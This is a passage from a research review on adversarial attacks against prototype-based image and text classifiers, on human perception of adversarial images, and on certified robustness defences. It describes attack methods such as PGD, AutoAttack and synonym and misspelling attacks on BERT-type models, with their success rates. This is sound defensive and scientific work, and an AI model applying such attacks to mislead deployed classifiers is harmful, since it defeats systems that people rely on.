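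PIP-Nets did not reliably detect unfamiliar inputs when Baniecki and Biecek tested them. They trained the networks to classify skin lesions or bone X-rays and then showed them photographs of birds. The networks never abstained, and on average they treated about 65 percent of the birds as familiar kinds of input, even with more favourable thresholds than those originally proposed for PIP-Net.

PIP-Net's failure on bird photographs may be due to its use of softmax to compute presence scores. Softmax makes each region of a photograph match some prototype, and that prototype may count towards a diagnosis. PIP-Net's designers had reported better results, but Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce them in their own set-up, so the failure may depend on the data or the training.

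### Proposed remedies

Hoffmann and colleagues describe their work as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They point out that anyone can see when a network confuses a bird's head with its stomach, but a similar mistake in a medical scan would be much harder to notice.

Adversarial training is the only remedy here with measured results against attacks that move prototypes. It cut the attacks' success rate by about two thirds or more, but it also lowered the networks' accuracy on clean pictures by around 20 percentage points. They then named the wrong bird in more than 40 percent of cases, which is too much accuracy to lose for steadier explanations.

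Sacha and colleagues address the problem of the box. Their method passes each training picture through the network twice, the second time with everything outside the matching region blacked out. An extra loss term penalises any difference between the two similarity maps s and s′:

L_align = ‖s − s′‖

They also cover random rectangles in the training pictures with grey or noise, so that the network learns to rely on smaller areas. They report that this improves the alignment of several existing designs. Better alignment makes the location of a match more trustworthy but doesn't show what the match is based on, since a network could still respond to compression traces inside the box.

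*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds an explanation to each of ProtoPNet's prototypes, because a picture of a patch can be ambiguous. According to Baniecki and Biecek, a 2025 design by Pach and colleagues ties prototypes to parts of the object and separates colour from other visual features. If it works as intended, a user could tell whether a blue wing matched because it was blue or because it was a wing. Matches like those between blue birds and blue cars would then be easier to recognise. However, better explanations of clean pictures do not by themselves make a network resistant to PGD.

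*Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* proposes a score for how clearly each prototype supports a single class. It is 1 if every prototype supports exactly one class and 0 if each supports all classes equally. The zero-detecting network took its prototypes from a four-layer network that scored only 0.14 despite 99.48 percent accuracy. The score would not detect a prototype that looks like a 0 but firmly supports "others", because it is calculated from the weights alone, not the picture. The paper therefore calls for training constraints or audits that compare a prototype's appearance with its effect on the classification.

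Baniecki and Biecek suggest replacing prototypes with named concepts, though they support this with argument rather than experiments. A concept bottleneck model first predicts attributes that people have labelled in the training pictures, such as the colour of a wing, and then predicts the class from those attributes alone. The model stores no patches for an attacker to exchange, and a user can check "red wing" against the picture more easily than a highlighted patch. However, the labels are expensive, and attackers could target methods that generate the concepts automatically. A neural network also still predicts the attributes, and Baniecki and Biecek cite earlier work that attacked such models with small perturbations and proposed adversarial training as a defence.

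Progress is hard to judge because most of the evidence comes from the same few image datasets of birds, cars and digits. Baniecki and Biecek consider the lack of prototype-based networks trained on ImageNet the biggest obstacle, because it rules out the standard tests of robustness.

### Prototypes in text classifiers

The most favourable results come from text. In *Robust Text Classification*, Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues (2023) added prototypes to the language models BERT, BART and Electra. The models sorted film reviews by sentiment, news articles by topic and encyclopedia entries by type. The attacks were all black-box and replaced words with near-synonyms or introduced misspellings.

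With the best settings, prototypes lowered the attacks' success rate in all 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. For example, one attack based on misspellings changed BERT's label for 42.6 percent of news articles, compared with 78.0 percent without prototypes. On film reviews, the strongest attacks still succeeded about 80 percent of the time, down from almost 100.

Sourati and colleagues chose the best settings by performance against the attacks, which favours the prototype versions. In a second test, they reused altered texts that had already fooled other models. Prototypes improved accuracy in 93.7 percent of cases with the best settings, but in only 31.2 percent when the researchers averaged over all settings. Ordinary models trained on altered texts did better than the prototype versions in 71.2 percent of cases, although they needed extra data.

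Networks resisted attacks poorly when they had only two prototypes or when training pulled the examples tightly around the prototypes. The second finding fits Su and colleagues' evidence that compact clusters do not protect an image classifier.

These results are compatible with those for images, because the attacks on text aimed only to change the label, and nobody tried to keep the label the same while changing which prototypes a text matched. In the successful attacks that Sourati and colleagues illustrate, the explanation changed along with the label. When an attack replaced "saint" with "street" in an entry about a sixth-century Welsh saint, the classifier labeled the entry a place, and its two most influential prototypes changed to ones for places. Someone who checked those prototypes could have seen what had gone wrong.

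## Whether people also see the change of category

Most experiments on adversarial attacks don't ask people whether the altered picture still belongs to its original category. They assume it does because the alteration is limited in size, and count any new label as the network's error.

Comparing people's answers with a network's gives four cases.

| Case | People | Network | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
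| Sensitivity-based example | Same category | New label | A clear photograph of a truck that the network labels "dog" |
| Shared change | New category | New label | A dog altered until people and the network both call it a cat |
| Invariance-based example | New category | Same label | A handwritten 3 altered into a 5 that the network still labels "3" |
| Indistinguishable pair | Cannot tell the two pictures apart | Different labels | Two seemingly identical photographs of a cat, labelled "tabby" and "Persian" |

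The terms "sensitivity-based" and "invariance-based" come from *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020). A pair of pictures that people can't tell apart is an extreme sensitivity-based example, because people can often see a perturbation without changing their minds about the category. Which term applies can also depend on how long someone looks at the picture.

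### Pictures seen for a fraction of a second

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed pictures to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by flashes of random black-and-white patterns. Participants had to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog, and completed between 140 and 950 trials each. With so little time, they made mistakes even on clean pictures, which made it possible to measure a small additional effect.

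The researchers could not compute gradients through a person, so they relied on attacks transferring from networks to people. They attacked ten networks at once, after adding a layer that blurs the edges of the picture as the eye does, and kept only perturbations that fooled all ten. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 out of 255, four times the usual limit of 8. As a control, they added each perturbation upside down. The flipped version has the same size and texture but no longer lines up with the animal, and it changed the answers of two other networks less than 1.5 percent of the time.

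In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report that people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher on the attacked pictures than on the controls, a difference of 0.66 standard deviations (Cohen's d). In the cat and dog task, 22 of 35 people were less accurate on attacked pictures than on flipped ones.

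A perturbation might cause errors simply by covering an important part of the animal, such as its muzzle. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included trials in which neither answer was right, such as an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" when the choices were cat and dog. The perturbation limit in these trials was 40. People chose the attacker's target significantly more often than half the time, so the perturbations did more than hide parts of the image.

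With unlimited time, people generally saw the original category. Elsayed and colleagues take this as evidence that the category had not changed and that people who saw the pictures only briefly were mistaken. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task with 50 people and no time limit, the difference was smaller, but people still made more errors on attacked pictures (13.5 percent) than on controls (8.9 percent). The researchers concede that some of the original effect may have come from hidden detail.

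### Small perturbations and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested perturbations of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255, a range that includes the usual limit. They ran three experiments, each with about 390 people. Participants saw two versions of the same picture side by side for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a given category. Each person made 96 such choices, plus a few easy ones to check their attention.

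In one experiment, people compared two versions of the same image, such as an omelette perturbed towards "cat" in one and "truck" in the other. Some trials asked which version looked more like a cat, and others which looked more like a truck. People's choices shifted with the question, in the direction the networks predicted. A preference for the sharper or less distorted version wouldn't explain this shift, because it would lead to the same choice for both questions.

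The effect was small but reliable. Averaged over all four perturbation sizes, people chose the predicted version between 3 and 7 percentage points more often than chance, depending on the experiment. Larger perturbations had a larger effect. With a limit of 2, people in the omelette experiment followed the attack on 52 percent of trials (d = 0.18), while a network not used to compute the attack followed it on 85.3 percent. When people had to say what a single picture showed, they made few errors even with a limit of 16.

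If each choice is treated as a softmax over two options, a choice rate of 52 percent corresponds to a logit difference of 0.08, and 85.3 percent to a difference of 1.76, about 22 times as large. For someone whose logit for "omelette" is 4 points above their logit for "cat", raising the cat logit by 0.08 would increase the probability of calling the picture a cat from 1.80 to 1.95 percent. This shift is detectable with the question about cats only because both pictures are equally good omelettes, so nothing else favours either answer. Inattentive answers also pull the human figure towards 50 percent, so the true ratio may be less than 22.

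The type of network also affected people's choices. In an experiment with 396 people, the researchers compared perturbations from vision transformers and convolutional networks, with a perturbation limit of 16. People more often chose the transformer's version as the better example of the target (d = 0.91). The transformers' perturbations contained more edges, although edge strength was only weakly correlated with people's preferences (0.16).

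### Perturbations made on robust networks

The perturbations in these experiments came mostly from ordinarily trained networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared such perturbations with those from adversarially trained networks. They used PGD to alter photographs from nine animal categories, such as dog, bird and crab, on four ResNet50s that differed only in how strongly they had been trained to resist attacks. The 119 participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, without a visual mask, and chose one of the nine categories.

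Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Perturbations from the best robust network led people to give an answer other than the original category about 90 percent of the time. In targeted attacks, people chose the attacker's category 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent by chance. Blending in a photograph from the target category, within the same limit on perturbation size, did not lead people to choose that category. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so these errors do not depend on a brief glimpse.

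These results are for a perturbation with a Euclidean length of 30. Gaziv and colleagues call this small because two ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart, and because random noise of that length hardly affects what people see. But their pictures have 150,528 colour values, so a perturbation of length 30 spread evenly would change each value by about 20/255. This is more than twice the usual limit of 8/255 and lies between the sizes used in the two earlier studies. The changes are visible, and some must be for a picture of a dog to look like a crab.

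The earlier classifier that adds up thousands of faint differences helps explain why these perturbations tend to resemble the target. A shift of 8/255 was enough to move each of its colour values, on average, to the wrong side of the halfway point between the two classes. Where the animals plainly differ, a value might start 0.2 on the correct side, and the same shift would leave it 0.169 on that side. Ordinary training uses both kinds of value, but adversarial training pushes the weights of the faint ones towards zero and keeps the others. The most effective perturbation of a given Euclidean length against the resulting classifier changes each value in proportion to its weight, so the change falls where the two animals visibly differ.

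The same reasoning applies to the features of deep networks, even though the networks are not linear. If training has removed a network's reliance on faint patterns, its gradient must follow larger ones, such as the outline of an ear or the texture of a shell. Attacking many networks at once may work similarly, because exploiting one network's quirks does not help fool the others. Elsayed and colleagues informally observed that an altered picture of a cat looked more like a dog as the number of attacked networks rose from one to ten.

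Gaziv and colleagues also used class means as targets. For each of nine new animal categories from another dataset, they averaged the robust network's features over 60 pictures, then altered photographs until their features approached one of these averages. People again tended to choose the target category, though less often than in the main experiment. When Sabour and colleagues copied features in an ordinary network, the altered car still looked like a car. In a robust network, moving a picture towards a class mean seems to require changes that people recognise too.

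The match between people and robust networks is still incomplete. People typically needed a perturbation about twice as large to be disrupted as often as a second robust network was. Training networks against larger perturbations did not always increase their effect on people. The effect was largest for networks trained against perturbations of length 3, and smaller for those trained against length 1 or length 10.

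*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) tests models that predict fMRI responses in brain areas that respond mainly to faces, bodies or scenes. It concludes that tiny perturbations shift the predictions along brain-like directions in models built on robust networks, but not in models built on standard ones. The study used existing fMRI data, and nobody had recorded how the brain responds to the perturbed pictures, so this is evidence about how closely the models resemble the brain, not about whether people see a change.

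### When people see a new category and the network does not

Tramèr and colleagues looked for pictures that change category for people while the network's answer stays the same. Let O(x) be the category that people assign to an image x, and f(x) the network's label. An altered image x* is an invariance-based example if

f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

People must also see some definite category in x*, so an unrecognisable smudge does not count.

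Such examples exist because pixel distance is a poor measure of what a picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with a Euclidean length of 19. Random noise of the same length leaves the bird plainly visible. A network that ignores every change of that length will classify the pineapple as a goldfinch, but one that responds to some of them may respond to the wrong ones.

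No fixed limit can avoid both errors on such a picture. Suppose the smallest change that turns a certain 3 into a 5 has size 0.3, but some meaningless noise has size 0.4. A network that keeps its label for all changes up to 0.4 mislabels the 5, while one that keeps its label only up to 0.29 has no protection against the noise. The researchers also prove that finding a distance that always matches people's judgments is as hard as solving the classification task, because with such a distance, one could classify any picture correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example.

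The experiment used handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A program compared each of 100 test digits with training images of other digits, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used the closest one to alter the original within the limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70 percent of the people agreed on the same new digit.

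| Permitted change | Made by | Digits that changed category for people |
|---|---|---|
| A small number of pixels, by any amount (about 26 on average in successful cases) | Program | 55% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| Every pixel, by up to 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

When the 0.3 attack changed which digit people saw, an ordinary network agreed with people's new label 33 percent of the time, while a network adversarially trained against changes of up to 0.3 never did. The comparison used a small number of digits, but the other robust networks also did worse than the ordinary one, and networks that resisted larger perturbations tended to make more of these errors.

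One network was mathematically proven to classify at least 87 percent of test digits correctly under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the program had altered within that limit, it gave the original label 96 percent of the time, but agreed with people's label 63 percent of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12 percent of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees a constant label, which is right only if the digit's category stays the same.

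A network can learn this excessive stability because the training digits are so uniform. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to an 8 in this dataset, and a change of 0.4 per pixel does not remove that clue. It would be a poor clue if the digits varied in size and thickness. Randomly rotating and shifting the training digits made the robust networks agree with people more often, but networks trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended one.

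A change of 0.4 equals 102/255, far beyond the limits for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which changes of 25/255 could reliably mislead people about CIFAR-10 photographs. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that attacks within 8/255 on a robust classifier for CIFAR-100 "not infrequently" changed what people saw as well as the classifier's answer. This was the researchers' own impression, not the result of an experiment. If it is correct, some of the errors counted against the best robust classifiers are cases in which people agree with the classifier.

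### Differences that people cannot see

Even a network that agrees with people about every clear picture may give different labels to two pictures that look identical to them. Kamberov, in *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, calls two inputs Doppelgängers if a person cannot tell them apart, and calls them adversarial if the classifier gives them different labels. In his example, the network MobileNetV2 labels two cat pictures "tabby" and "Persian", though most people cannot tell the pictures apart.

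Indistinguishability is not transitive. Someone may be unable to tell A from B, or B from C, and still see that A differs from C. Suppose people notice a difference in brightness only if one light is at least 2 percent brighter than the other. Lights of 100 and 101 units look the same, as do 101 and 102, but 100 and 102 look different. A classifier that labels 100 "dim" and 200 "bright" must switch labels somewhere in between, at a one-unit step that nobody can see. No training method can prevent this, because any pair of categories would have such a boundary.

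A classifier can avoid separating inputs that look alike if there is a visible gap between groups of inputs. Suppose every light is either between 100 and 110 units or between 190 and 200. A classifier with two labels can put its boundary in the gap, so lights that look alike always get the same label. With three labels, it would have to divide one of the groups, and some lights that look alike would get different labels. Kamberov proves that, in general, a classifier can avoid these adversarial Doppelgängers only if it has no more labels than there are groups unconnected by chains of look-alike inputs.

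The argument covers every possible input, including ones nobody has photographed. If a chain of imperceptible changes could turn a dog into a cat, every classifier with those two labels, including a person's own rule for applying the words, would have adversarial Doppelgängers somewhere. The argument does not show that any lie near clear photographs of dogs, where ordinary attacks find them.

Whether a typical attack produces true Doppelgängers depends on how well people detect perturbations. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), participants sorted 50 images, half of them attacked, into "perturbed" and "clean". They identified 42 percent of the attacked images when the perturbation was limited to 16/255, and 27.4 percent when it was limited to 8/255. These figures do not show that the attacked images were indistinguishable from the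 originals, because people who miss a perturbation in a single image may still notice it when they compare the two side by side.

A second test in the same paper shows that attacks with the same size limit can differ widely in how visible they are. Ten people saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks that all had a size limit of 16/255, and had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed. They picked 84 percent of the images from one attack and about 30 percent from two of the others.

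### Asking people to choose between networks

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, avoid assuming that the category stays the same. They search for an image that two networks classify differently and then ask people what it shows. At least one network must be wrong, and no one has to know in advance which. If network A should see a 7 and network B a 3, the search maximises

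min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

Each network gives every digit a separate probability, so the probabilities need not add up to one. If A gives 0.9 to 7 and 0.05 to 3, while B gives 0.8 to 3 and 0.1 to 7, the score is 0.8. The researchers treated scores of at least 0.75 as controversial enough. Unlike an attack on a photograph, the search starts from random noise. It also has no limit on how much the image can change.

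In the first experiment, which compared nine models, 30 people rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present in 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits. When both models in a pair had learned only to separate the digits, their controversial images usually looked meaningless to people, like the static that fooled LeNet. Training one such network on pictures without digits did not fix this.

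The model that best matched people's answers learns what images of each digit look like and classifies a picture by which digit would best account for it. This is closer to comparing an input with a prototype than to measuring its distance from a boundary. But on the ordinary digits alone, the networks trained only to separate classes predicted people's answers better than it did.

A second experiment tested 60 people and seven models that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Each half of the group saw its own set of 420 controversial images, plus 60 ordinary ones. A hybrid model, trained both to classify images and to recognise which images are likely, predicted people's responses best. Two adversarially trained networks came next, and did not differ significantly from the hybrid on the controversial images alone. The target categories of these two networks were also easier to see in the images,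 which fits the results of Gaziv and colleagues. No model in either experiment predicted people's responses as well as other people's responses did. Wei and colleagues later used the same kind of disagreement between models to find digits that people disagree about.

### Shared features or different kinds of response

These experiments may mean that people and networks share some of the predictive but fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues describe. The omelette experiment is the best evidence for this, because the perturbations were small, viewing time was unlimited and the answers depended on the question. Across the three experiments with paired pictures, the images that influenced people more also tended to influence an untested network more, but the correlations were only between 0.13 and 0.29.

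Forced-choice tests can also overstate how closely human perception matches a network's. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019), people could often anticipate the labels that networks gave to a wide range of fooling images, including television static and collages of features. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that this agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. They attribute much of the agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, which were easier to make because the list of possible answers was short. When they controlled for such factors in five experiments, agreement fell close to chance.

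Veerabadran and colleagues used much subtler perturbations, and their paired design rules out some of these guesses. But a person can guess that faint stripes look more like a cat than a truck without mistaking an omelette for a cat. The experiment shows that a perturbation carries some information people can use, but not that they rely on it when they name things, as the networks evidently do, so it is misleading to describe both responses as "being fooled".

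The results of Gaziv and colleagues are stronger, because people named a different animal. But these perturbations came from robust networks, which had learned to ignore fragile features, and perturbations from an ordinary network of the same design had almost no effect. The sensitivity that people share with the robust networks is therefore mostly to larger, visible patterns. If a photograph of a dog has changed so much that most people see a crab, a network that answers "crab" has arguably made no mistake.

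## Defences built on prototypes and what they guarantee

The robust networks in Gaziv and colleagues' experiment came from adversarial training, the usual baseline for other defences. Prototype-based defences try to improve on it by controlling where the classes lie in feature space. Some come with a certificate, a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the label of a particular picture.

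### The standard of comparison

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst losses an attacker could cause:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program runs a few steps of PGD and uses the resulting image. With ten steps, each update takes about eleven forward and backward passes through the network instead of one. This training doesn't guarantee that the network is robust, because PGD may have missed a worse perturbation.

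To find adversarial inputs that PGD misses, researchers also test defences with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that needs no tuning. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) report in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* that Croce and Hein, who invented AutoAttack, tested it on 49 published defences and found lower accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 defences and 30 points for eight.

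Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, trained a ResNet-18 with several defences under the same conditions. The table gives accuracy on clean test images and under AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255. The last two rows are prototype methods, explained below.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
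|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 0.0% | 76.2% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 83.8% | 48.2% | 57.9% | 25.0% |
| TRADES | 81.4% | 49.0% | 58.0% | 25.1% |
| Hypersphere embedding | 80.3% | 47.3% | 57.1% | 25.7% |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.6% | 49.2% | 59.8% | 25.4% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 18 on CIFAR-100, and the network still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. These figures are useful for comparing methods, but they are not the best reported. Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached 61.6 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same limit, under the attack they used.

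### Pulling examples in and pushing prototypes apart

If an attack works by moving a picture from one cluster to another, making the clusters tighter and farther apart seems a natural defence. In 2019, Mustafa and colleagues confined the classes to separate convex polytopes (many-sided regions) in a network's hidden layers. In 2020, Pang and colleagues combined adversarial training with hypersphere embedding, which scales all feature and weight vectors to the same length and adds a margin to the angles between them.

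Adv-DPNP, the method of Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues, gives each class c a single vector that serves as both its prototype and its weight vector. All these vectors have the same length. The training loss adds two terms to those of TRADES. One pulls the feature vector h of each image towards the prototype of its class:

pull = (λ/2) · ‖h − prototype of the correct class‖²

The other pushes each prototype away from its nearest rival. It adds up the square roots of the differences between the two prototypes along each feature, and rewards a larger total. Widening a difference from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the total, while widening it from 9 to 10 adds only 0.16, so the push is strongest between prototypes that are close together.

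During training, attacked images adjust only the layers that compute the features, so only clean images move the prototypes. Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues argue that earlier methods were less robust than the leading defences partly because attacked images could shift the prototypes those methods used.

The measured benefit is small. Compared with plain adversarial training, Adv-DPNP gained 0.9 points of clean accuracy and 1.0 point under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. With 10,000 test images, each figure has a sampling uncertainty of about half a point. On CIFAR-100 it gained 1.9 points of clean accuracy but was slightly less robust than hypersphere embedding.

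On CIFAR-10, the average angle between a class's prototype and the nearest other prototype was 74 degrees with adversarial training and 95 degrees with Adv-DPNP, close to the maximum of about 96 degrees for ten evenly spaced classes. Despite this wider spacing, robust accuracy improved by only one point.

Tight clusters on clean images are not a reliable sign of robustness. The ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between them was 0.029 for clean images in the undefended network, 0.059 with Adv-DPNP and 0.082 with adversarial training. The undefended network had the tightest clusters, yet it misclassified every image under AutoAttack. Under PGD its ratio rose to 0.60, while that of Adv-DPNP rose only to 0.084. This agrees with Su and colleagues' finding that clusters can form whether or not a network resists attack.

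Distances in feature space cannot by themselves guarantee anything about pixels. Multiplying every feature and every prototype by ten puts the prototypes ten times as far apart, but each picture is still nearest to the same prototype, so every attack works as before.

### A certificate for prototypes in pixel space

The problem disappears if the prototypes are images and the classifier measures distances in pixel space. *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* (Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, 2020) derives a robustness certificate for such classifiers.

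Let d⁺ be the distance from a correctly classified picture x to the nearest prototype of its own class, and d⁻ the distance to the nearest prototype of any other class. An attacker adds a perturbation δ. By the triangle inequality, no distance can change by more than the size of δ. The distance to the correct prototype is therefore at most d⁺ + ‖δ‖, and the distance to every wrong prototype is at least d⁻ − ‖δ‖. The label cannot change as long as

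d⁺ + ‖δ‖ < d⁻ − ‖δ‖, which means ‖δ‖ < (d⁻ − d⁺) / 2

A perturbation smaller than half the gap between the two distances therefore cannot change the label, whatever method the attacker uses. For example, if the distances are 3 and 5, the certified size is 1. The argument works for the Euclidean norm, the maximum norm and any other distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, provided the classifier and the attack limit use the same one.

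The certificate can be smaller than the true margin. In the earlier example with prototypes at 0 and 4 on a line, a point at 1 has distances of 1 and 3, so half the difference is 1, which equals its margin. If the point moves 3 units parallel to the border, the distances become 3.16 and 4.24. Half the difference is then only 0.54, although the margin is still 1.

Saralajew and colleagues tested this with generalized learning vector quantization (GLVQ), which adjusts its prototypes during training to minimise

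(d⁺ − d⁻) / (d⁺ + d⁻)

This loss favours a large gap. For comparison, the table includes prototypes trained with softmax and the usual cross-entropy loss. It also includes interval bound propagation, which trains ordinary neural networks to have provable limits on their outputs. A picture counts as certified if the classifier labels it correctly and the proof covers every change up to the limit. The limit per pixel is 0.3 for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

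| Method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, certified | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 96.3% | 79.4% | 40.7% | 20.4% |
| Prototypes trained with softmax | 98.3% | no certificate | 45.3% | no certificate |
| Interval bound propagation | 98.3% | 92.0% | 49.5% | 32.0% |

PGD reduced GLVQ's accuracy to 83.6 percent on MNIST and 20.5 percent on CIFAR-10, close to the certified figures. The softmax-trained prototypes were more accurate on clean images, but PGD reduced their accuracy to 0 and 1 percent. Prototypes alone therefore do not make a classifier robust, even when they are in pixel space.

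A likely reason is that softmax compares squared distances. Suppose a picture is 100 units from the correct prototype and 100.1 from a wrong one. The squared distances differ by about 20, which makes the classifier almost certain, but half the gap between the distances themselves is only 0.05. Training can therefore make the loss very small without making the picture safe from small changes.

Once the classifier has found the two distances, GLVQ's certificate needs one extra calculation. Randomised smoothing, which labels many noisy copies of a picture and uses the results to bound the effect of an attack, needs at least a hundred passes through a network. One version takes 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 picture, long enough for GLVQ to certify the entire test set. But two versions of smoothing certified roughly 66 and 73 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures against perturbations of Euclidean length 36/255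 (about 0.14), compared with 44 percent for the best prototype model. Smoothing's guarantee depends on random samples, so it is not absolute.

The certificate can also serve as a detector that an attacker limited to perturbations of size ε cannot evade. If half the gap for an incoming picture is greater than ε, no such perturbation can have changed the label the classifier gives it. The system can reject every other picture. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, this rule wrongly rejected about 20 percent of clean digits.

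### Components shared between classes

A GLVQ model needs separate prototypes for every class. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) instead uses components, which are stored patterns that several classes can share. The similarity between a component and an input at distance d is exp(−d/σ), a radial basis function (RBF) in which σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. A class can gain evidence from the presence of some components and the absence of others.

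The triangle inequality gives a certificate here too. A perturbation of size r changes each distance by at most r, so it multiplies each similarity by a factor between exp(−r/σ) and exp(r/σ). In the simplest case, where only the presence of components counts and all have the same σ, the label is safe if

r < (σ/2) · ln(p_correct / p_rival)

If σ is 1 and the two class scores are 0.6 and 0.1, the certified size is about 0.90. Saralajew and colleagues extend this bound to evidence from absent components and to squared distances, and turn it into a training loss. They tested small models on MNIST, with 20 components or two GLVQ prototypes per class, and perturbations of Euclidean length 1.

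| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLVQ | 80.5% | 59.6% | 32.3% |
| Components, ordinary loss | 87.4% | 68.1% | 0.2% |
| Components, robust loss | 87.8% | 62.8% | 15.2% |
| Flexible components, ordinary loss | 95.9% | 84.5% | 0.0% |

A flexible component is a flat surface in pixel space rather than a single point, so it can cover variations of a digit. The model with flexible components resisted AutoAttack best but had no useful certificate. Its true resistance is between 0 and 84.5 percent, because AutoAttack may miss perturbations that fool the model and the certified figure may be too low. Saralajew and colleagues attribute the low certified figures to repeated use of the triangle inequality, which gives a worst-case bound at every step. They do not know why all the small models withstood the attacks so well.

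A version with a deep feature extractor correctly classified 87.8 percent of photographs of 200 bird species, but its bound applies only in feature space.

### Dividing by the Lipschitz constant

To carry a certificate from feature space to pixels, one needs to know how much the feature extractor can stretch distances. Let h(x) be the feature vector of picture x. The extractor has Lipschitz constant L if, for all pictures x and x′,

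‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

If the feature map has Lipschitz constant L, a perturbation of length r moves the features by at most L · r. If half the gap in feature space is g, the label is safe as long as L · r is less than g, so the certified size in pixel space is g/L.

Suppose an image's features are 3 units from the nearest correct prototype and 5 units from the nearest wrong one, which makes g = 1. With L = 1, the certificate covers every perturbation of length less than 1. If the attacker spreads the perturbation evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value can shift by up to about 4.6/255. With L = 100, the certified length falls to 0.01 and the shift to less than 0.05/255, which is too small to matter.

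Dividing all features by 100 would lower L from 100 to 1, but it would also shrink the gap by the same factor, so the certified size would stay at 0.01. A small Lipschitz constant is therefore useful only if the classes stay well apart. For example, a network that gives every picture the same features has L = 0 but cannot classify anything.

Khalid and Paaßen (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*, prove this division rule and try to train networks that satisfy it. They add random noise to each training image and penalise the network if this moves the image's features too far. With L = 1 and a GLVQ output layer, accuracy was about 98 percent on clean MNIST digits and 70 percent on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. Under single-step attacks, this combination was more robust than the same network without Lipschitz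 training or with an ordinary output layer.

Khan and colleagues extended the experiments with PGD and the CW attack, which searches for the smallest successful change. They also report a mistake in preliminary experiments with L = 1. The attack was set up to increase the Lipschitz penalty as well as the classification loss, which weakened it and made the network look much more robust than it was. The earlier paper also used L = 1, but they do not say whether the mistake affected its results.

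The new experiments use L = 0.032. The table compares GLVQ output layers on networks trained with and without the Lipschitz penalty. "Broken pairs" are neighbouring images whose features were farther apart than L allows.

| Measure | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, without penalty | 97.8% | 79.2% | 76.4% |
| Clean accuracy, with penalty | 98.1% | 76.5% | 67.2% |
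| Average length of CW attack, without penalty | 1.57 | 0.194 | 0.387 |
| Average length of CW attack, with penalty | 2.93 | 0.194 | 0.414 |
| Broken pairs, with penalty | 25% | 95% | 55% |

On MNIST, under PGD with a limit of 0.2 per pixel, the network with the penalty kept 52.9 percent accuracy, while every network without it fell almost to zero. On CIFAR-10, the penalty did not help against the CW attack. The average successful perturbation was about a ninth as long as one that changes every colour value by 8/255.

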